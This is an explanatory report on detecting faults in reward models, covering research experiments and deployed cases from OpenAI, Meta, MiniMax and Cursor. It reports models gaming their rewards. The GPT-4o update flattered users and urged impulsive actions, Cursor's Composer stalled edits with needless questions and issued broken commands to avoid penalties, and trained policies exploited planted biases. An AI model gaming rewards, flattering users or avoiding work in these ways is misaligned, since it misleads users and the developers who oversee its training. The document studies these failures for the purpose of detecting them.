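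He and colleagues also used the biases to repair reward models. They inserted a bias into answers that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, this raised RM-Mistral-7B's score from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so targeting the biases added only 2.5 of the 8.5 points. On another benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, it added 4.4 of 5.5 points. Their main experiments evaluate the repaired models on test sets, not by training a policy, which might find a way around the repair.

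### Looking for biases with sparse autoencoders

Paired tests treat the reward model as a black box. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates another network's internal activations into a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. *SteerRM* (2026) gives the usual training loss as

$$\lVert h-\mathrm{Dec}(f)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

where h is the activation, f the list of features and Dec the decoder, which turns the features back into an activation. The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. If the method works well, an examiner can recognise what a feature stands for, such as bullet points or apologies, from the texts that activate it.

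SARM uses this to build a new, more readable reward model instead of examining an existing one. SAFER, which He and colleagues cite, uses it to study safety-related features inside reward models. SteerRM uses it to find features that respond to formatting, then suppresses them when the reward model scores an answer, without retraining the model.

*SteerRM* finds the formatting features by generating pairs of answers that differ in format and checking which features respond. This is a paired test inside the network, and someone still has to name the bias beforehand. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that a sparse decomposition does not by itself determine which feature represents which attribute, so it trains chosen features to represent length, sycophancy and confidence.

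Searching for biases without naming one in advance is harder. *Interpreting Preference Models w Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did not find all the features that affected the reward, and expresses doubt that its approach is better than simply looking at what the reward model scores highly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) is more optimistic, finding a pattern in the features that distinguishes unstable preferences from robust ones. It leaves to future work whether monitoring these features while a policy trains would predict exploitation.

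### Planting a known bias

When a policy misbehaves in ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which faults the reward contained, so nobody can say how many of them the rollouts missed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses a language model as a judge, which scores answers against a written list of criteria. The training reward is

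$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

J_clean is the judge's ordinary score, from 0 to 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains one particular feature and to 0 otherwise. The main experiments use α = 0.5, so a mediocre answer with a J_clean of 0.5 that includes the feature gets the same total score as a perfect answer without it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time. The lexical bias rewards particular words, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free". The tone bias rewards kind or reassuring phrases, the self-praise bias rewards answers that praise themselves, and the format bias rewards a rigid three-part structure. They paired each bias with two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, and trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, in each of the eight resulting settings.

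They date the start of exploitation from two measurements. One is the average gap between the biased and clean rewards, which equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus. The other is how often the feature appears among the highest-scoring answers. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often. The gap thresholds correspond to 16 to 24 percent of answers earning the bonus, so the feature is already fairly common at the step they count as the start.

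| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | not given | Never |
| HealthBench | Format | not given | Never |

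In the last two settings, the reward was just as wrong as in the others, but the policy did not exploit it during a normal-length training run. Someone who judged these rewards by rollouts would have accepted both.

### Why some biases take longer to appear

Wang, Hao and colleagues use "discoverability" to mean how quickly a policy finds a bias. They relate it to the odds ratio in the table, which measures whether the feature tends to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. Suppose the feature appears in 20 percent of successful answers and 30 percent of unsuccessful ones. The odds of it appearing are then 0.25 and 0.43, so the ratio is 0.58. A ratio below 1 means that answers with the feature succeed less often, so training for quality discourages the feature. If the ratio is 1 or more, training for quality does not discourage the feature and may make it more common.

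The table fits this explanation within each dataset, but there are only six runs. The additional runs with other bonus sizes fit it less well than Wang, Hao and colleagues claim. With α = 0.3, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench (0.88 and 0.79), yet its exploitation began later (step 316, compared with step 133). With α = 1, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and the starting steps were 262 and 70. The odds ratio alone is therefore not enough to predict how long a test run needs to be.

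How often the policy produces the feature on its own probably also matters. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the two settings showed no exploitation because the feature was rare. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The bonus affects training only if some answers in a group have the feature and others lack it. If the feature occurs once in 10,000 answers and each group has eight answers, only about one group in 1,250 includes it.

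Exploitability is how quickly the feature spreads once the policy has found it. In the HealthBench run with the lexical bias, the share of answers with the feature rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. The format bias on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the words every time but the format only 66 percent of the time. A bias that rewards a difficult behaviour therefore spreads gradually, so a designer has more time to react but no sudden change to notice.

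A 100-step test run would have reached the start of exploitation in two of the eight settings, a 200-step run in three and a 500-step run in six. Smaller errors take longer to exploit. Reducing the bonus on HealthBench's lexical bias from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed exploitation from step 91 to step 133. A short run is therefore most likely to find large errors in behaviour the policy already shows.

### Whether the designer would notice

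A designer who looks only at test scores can also miss exploitation. On the HealthBench questions, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policies that exploited the lexical and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model. Only the self-praising policy scored below it, at 36.1. Without the 47.4 for comparison, a designer would probably have concluded that two of the three flawed rewards worked.

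General tests can be even less informative. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to a wide range of questions, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the judging model favors some of the same habits.

They also built a language model agent that detects shortcuts from the training logs. It is given the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how often it occurs and narrows down when it began. The best version's estimates of the starting steps were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, 82 of them in the gradual format run, and it cost about 5 cents per run. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 steps raised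 no alarm in any of the three HealthBench runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so these results do not measure the detectors' false alarm rate.

Knowing when a policy changed does not always reveal what it exploited. One version of the detector placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench within one step of its true onset, but described the fault as a formatting template. A paired test would have corrected this, because adding self-praise to an answer earns a bonus of 0.5 and adding the template earns none. In such cases, rollouts can suggest a possible fault, which direct inspection can then confirm or reject.

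To find out which check is faster, someone would have to run both on the same flawed rewards and time how long each takes to detect the flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured only the training side, while He and colleagues and Christian and colleagues examined reward models without training policies on them. CHERRL's construction does allow a partial answer. An examiner who thought of the right feature could have found any of the eight biases with a few pairs, including the two that training never exposed, while the training experiments used about 2,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. But an examiner might never think to test whether a kind closing phrase is rewarded, whereas six of the policies found their bonus without being told about it.

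Real faults may be harder for both checks to find, because the planted biases are simple and come one at a time, while a real judge has many that overlap. The clean judge is also a language model with its own biases, although its scores differed from those of two human checkers by only 0.095 on average.

### A keyword that loses in pairs but wins in selection

In CHERRL, a paired test would predict which way training pushes the policy. That prediction can fail if the policy's answers differ in more than the feature under test. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested four outside reward models on 1,000 pairs of similar answers, where one answer in each pair contained the keyword "AI" and the other didn't. All four usually gave the answer without the keyword a higher score. But when the same reward models scored a language model's own answers for best-of-n sampling,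 which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, they gave answers with the keyword a higher score on average.

| Reward model | Pairs won by the keyword | Mean score in pairs, with / without keyword | Mean score in sampling, with / without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | 3.18 / 7.70 | −6.34 / −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.07 / −0.04 | −0.10 / −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 8.96 / 10.53 | 6.43 / −0.11 |
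| QRM | 30.3% | 2.75 / 3.11 | 2.44 / 1.42 |

The likely explanation is that Hahm and colleagues had trained the language model so that its answers with the keyword were helpful and safe, while many of the others were poor or harmful. For Skywork-Reward, the keyword lowers the score by about 4.5 points in pairs, but sampled answers that contain it score 31 points higher than those that don't. If the keyword lowers the score equally in both cases, the difference in quality must be worth about 36 points. Selecting by score therefore also favors answers with the keyword, and their share grew as n increased.

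Results from two ordinary language models support this explanation. As n rose from 4 to 16, the share of SARM's selected answers that contained the keyword fell from 15.6 to 13.4 percent for one model and from 17.6 to 14.8 percent for the other. The paired test had predicted the right direction for these two models.

A designer who saw the keyword spread would be wrong to blame the reward model, which correctly preferred the better answers. An examiner who relied only on the paired test would have expected the keyword to become rarer. Scoring a few hundred of the policy's own answers would have corrected that expectation without any training.

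### Reading the reward back from a trained policy

An examiner who has a trained policy but no separate reward model can still run a paired test, by reconstructing the reward from the policy. If training maximised a reward with a drift penalty of weight β, the reward of answer y to prompt x is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where π is the trained policy, π_ref the reference model and c(x) an unknown number for each prompt. With β = 0.1, an answer whose probability doubled during training gains 0.07 points. The unknown number cancels out within a pair, because both answers belong to the same prompt.

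DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, so the only reward to examine is the one reconstructed from the policy. Hahm and colleagues trained one policy with DPO and one ordinary reward model on the same comparisons, in which about 44 percent of the preferred answers contained the keyword but only 3 percent of the rejected ones did. The reconstructed reward was higher for the answer with the keyword in 74.4 percent of the test pairs, compared with 76.9 percent for the ordinary reward model. It therefore showed almost the same bias, but it could be examined only after the policy had learned that bias.

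## Faults found in deployed systems

Faults in the rewards used to train commercial language models are unintended, so developers have to discover both that a reward is wrong and what is wrong with it. In 2025 and 2026, several developers published accounts of doing this. In most of these accounts, the developer first noticed a problem in the trained model's behaviour, sometimes only after millions of people had used the model.

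### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a language model's odd verbal habit to a single reward. In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

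A change of this size is easy to miss before release. Suppose the word "goblin" goes from appearing in 1 in 10,000 answers to 2.75 in 10,000. Someone who reads 1,000 answers from the new model has about a three in four chance of never seeing it. Counting words in millions of real conversations makes the increase obvious, but by then the model is already in use.

A few months later, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4. This time the company found that most of them came from Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality that accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

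The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was contributing. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half.

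This is weaker evidence than a paired test would have given, because an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning made creature words more common in the model's answers, and some of these answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the answers it is given. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

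In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning these creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

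The hypothesis came from the model's behaviour, after people noticed a strange word in its answers and usage figures linked the word to one personality. OpenAI then found the cause by examining the reward's scores. It could have run the same audit before training, since the audit requires only the reward and some answers with and without the word, but someone would first have had to think of testing for goblins. An automated search like the one Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used to discover a preference for redundant spacing might have suggested that test. Even then, nobody could have predicted from the reward's scores that the word would spread to ordinary answers, because the reward never scored those.

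### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, another model used in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail.

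The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the reward from user ratings scores it 2 points above. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, the flattering answer scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher. Neither reward has changed, so an examiner who inspected each one separately would miss the reversal. To find it, she would have to score both answers with the weighted sum.

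Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests on the trained model. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

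The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. If users favour flattery in the ratings used for the reward, they will also favour it in the test. The rollout method passed a faulty reward here, even though the rollouts contained the bad behaviour, because the people judging them shared the reward's bias.

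| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The withdrawal began four days after the release, much sooner than in the goblin case, but ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, who were in effect testing it.

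OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. These checks all examine the trained model. OpenAI also said it would revise how it collects and weights feedback, but neither post describes a test of the combined reward before training. Scoring a few hundred pairs of honest and flattering answers would have taken very little work, and people at the company already had sycophancy in mind as a fault, unlike goblins.

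Such a test would still have needed good examples. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, writes that the company hadn't run the right tests, but he also asks what those tests would have shown.

### Farewells, long answers and unnecessary questions

Meta's researchers checked a learned reward in several ways before training on it, but the resulting policy still exploited it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a reward model called P[Love], which predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will attach a heart to an answer. It scored answers that had received a heart above those that had not about 85 percent of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in Meta's A/B tests. Its correlation with answer length, a common source of trouble, was only 0.10.

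Researchers trained three policies with different weights on P[Love], alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave each policy at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn of a conversation that the user had not ended. Only about 0.1 percent of answers receive a heart, so a 28 percent increase means about 280 more hearts per million answers. The word "bye" appeared in about 21,000 more answers per million. Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the training data, where messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a conversation.

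P[Love] predicted hearts, as its designers had trained it to do, and the policies trained on it received more of them. Tests of its accuracy also used hearts as the reference, so they could not show that a heart is an imperfect sign of a good conversation. Simpler kinds of inspection could show this. Han and colleagues read answers that P[Love] scored highly and found that many were farewells, and counting "bye" in the training data takes minutes. One training run, by comparison, used 256 H100 GPUs for one to two days, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 GPU hours.

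The researchers needed trained policies to find out how much weight on P[Love] was safe, because inspecting the reward function would not have shown at what weight the goodbyes became a nuisance. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes and classed the policy as free of visible reward hacking, though its use of "bye" had almost tripled.

Testing for a bias before training does not always prevent it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a reward model that scored longer answers higher regardless of the quality of their reasoning. The developers trained it on more varied lengths, added examples designed to expose its weaknesses and refined its architecture. These measures and the accompanying tests frequently failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. The developers therefore monitored the policy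 during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer without getting better. One possible reason for the failures is that a bias too slight to notice in a test can still determine, thousands of times in a row, which answers training reinforces.

Cursor, which makes coding software, does much of its checking on live users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it turns users' reactions into a reward for its coding model, Composer, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to users' code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Its editing rate fell sharply until the developers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

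A second fault at Cursor came from how the company prepared its training data. Composer often has to issue commands, for instance to open a file, and Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Inspecting the reward's scores would not have revealed this fault, because the discarded examples had no scores.

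### Limits of developers' reports

These cases overstate how often faults first show up in behaviour, because developers seldom publish the faults they catch before release. Suppose a company finds 90 faulty reward functions by inspection and fixes them, then discovers another 10 only after customers complain. If it publishes only those 10, readers will see none of the faults that inspection caught.

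Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a partial exception. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), discusses a bug that trained a model to imitate bad behaviour. Anthropic caught it early enough to restart the run from an earlier point. Mowshowitz also covers a fault in which the reward calculation had access to reasoning that should have been hidden from it, in up to 5.1 percent of one model's training episodes. More than once, Anthropic had believed it had closed almost all such leaks and then found others. But the company calls the failures it disclosed a representative sample, and Mowshowitz sees signs that it withheld at least one item entirely. Anthropic has since said it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour.

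Developers also decide how to describe their own mistakes. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. The Decoder adds that management approved the release to prioritise engagement, and that the version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems. OpenAI's posts describe the restored version only as more balanced.

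The causes that developers name are also hard to confirm. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o failure an early assessment, and for both GPT-4o and the goblins, it has not published results from a second model trained the same way but without the suspect reward. Han and colleagues did train such a model, by setting the weight on P[Love] to 0, so their evidence that the reward caused the farewells is much stronger. None of these developers ran a thorough inspection and a separate training run on the same faulty reward to see which would expose the fault sooner. OpenAI's accounts can be used to compare delays but not expense, because they don't give the cost of either investigation.
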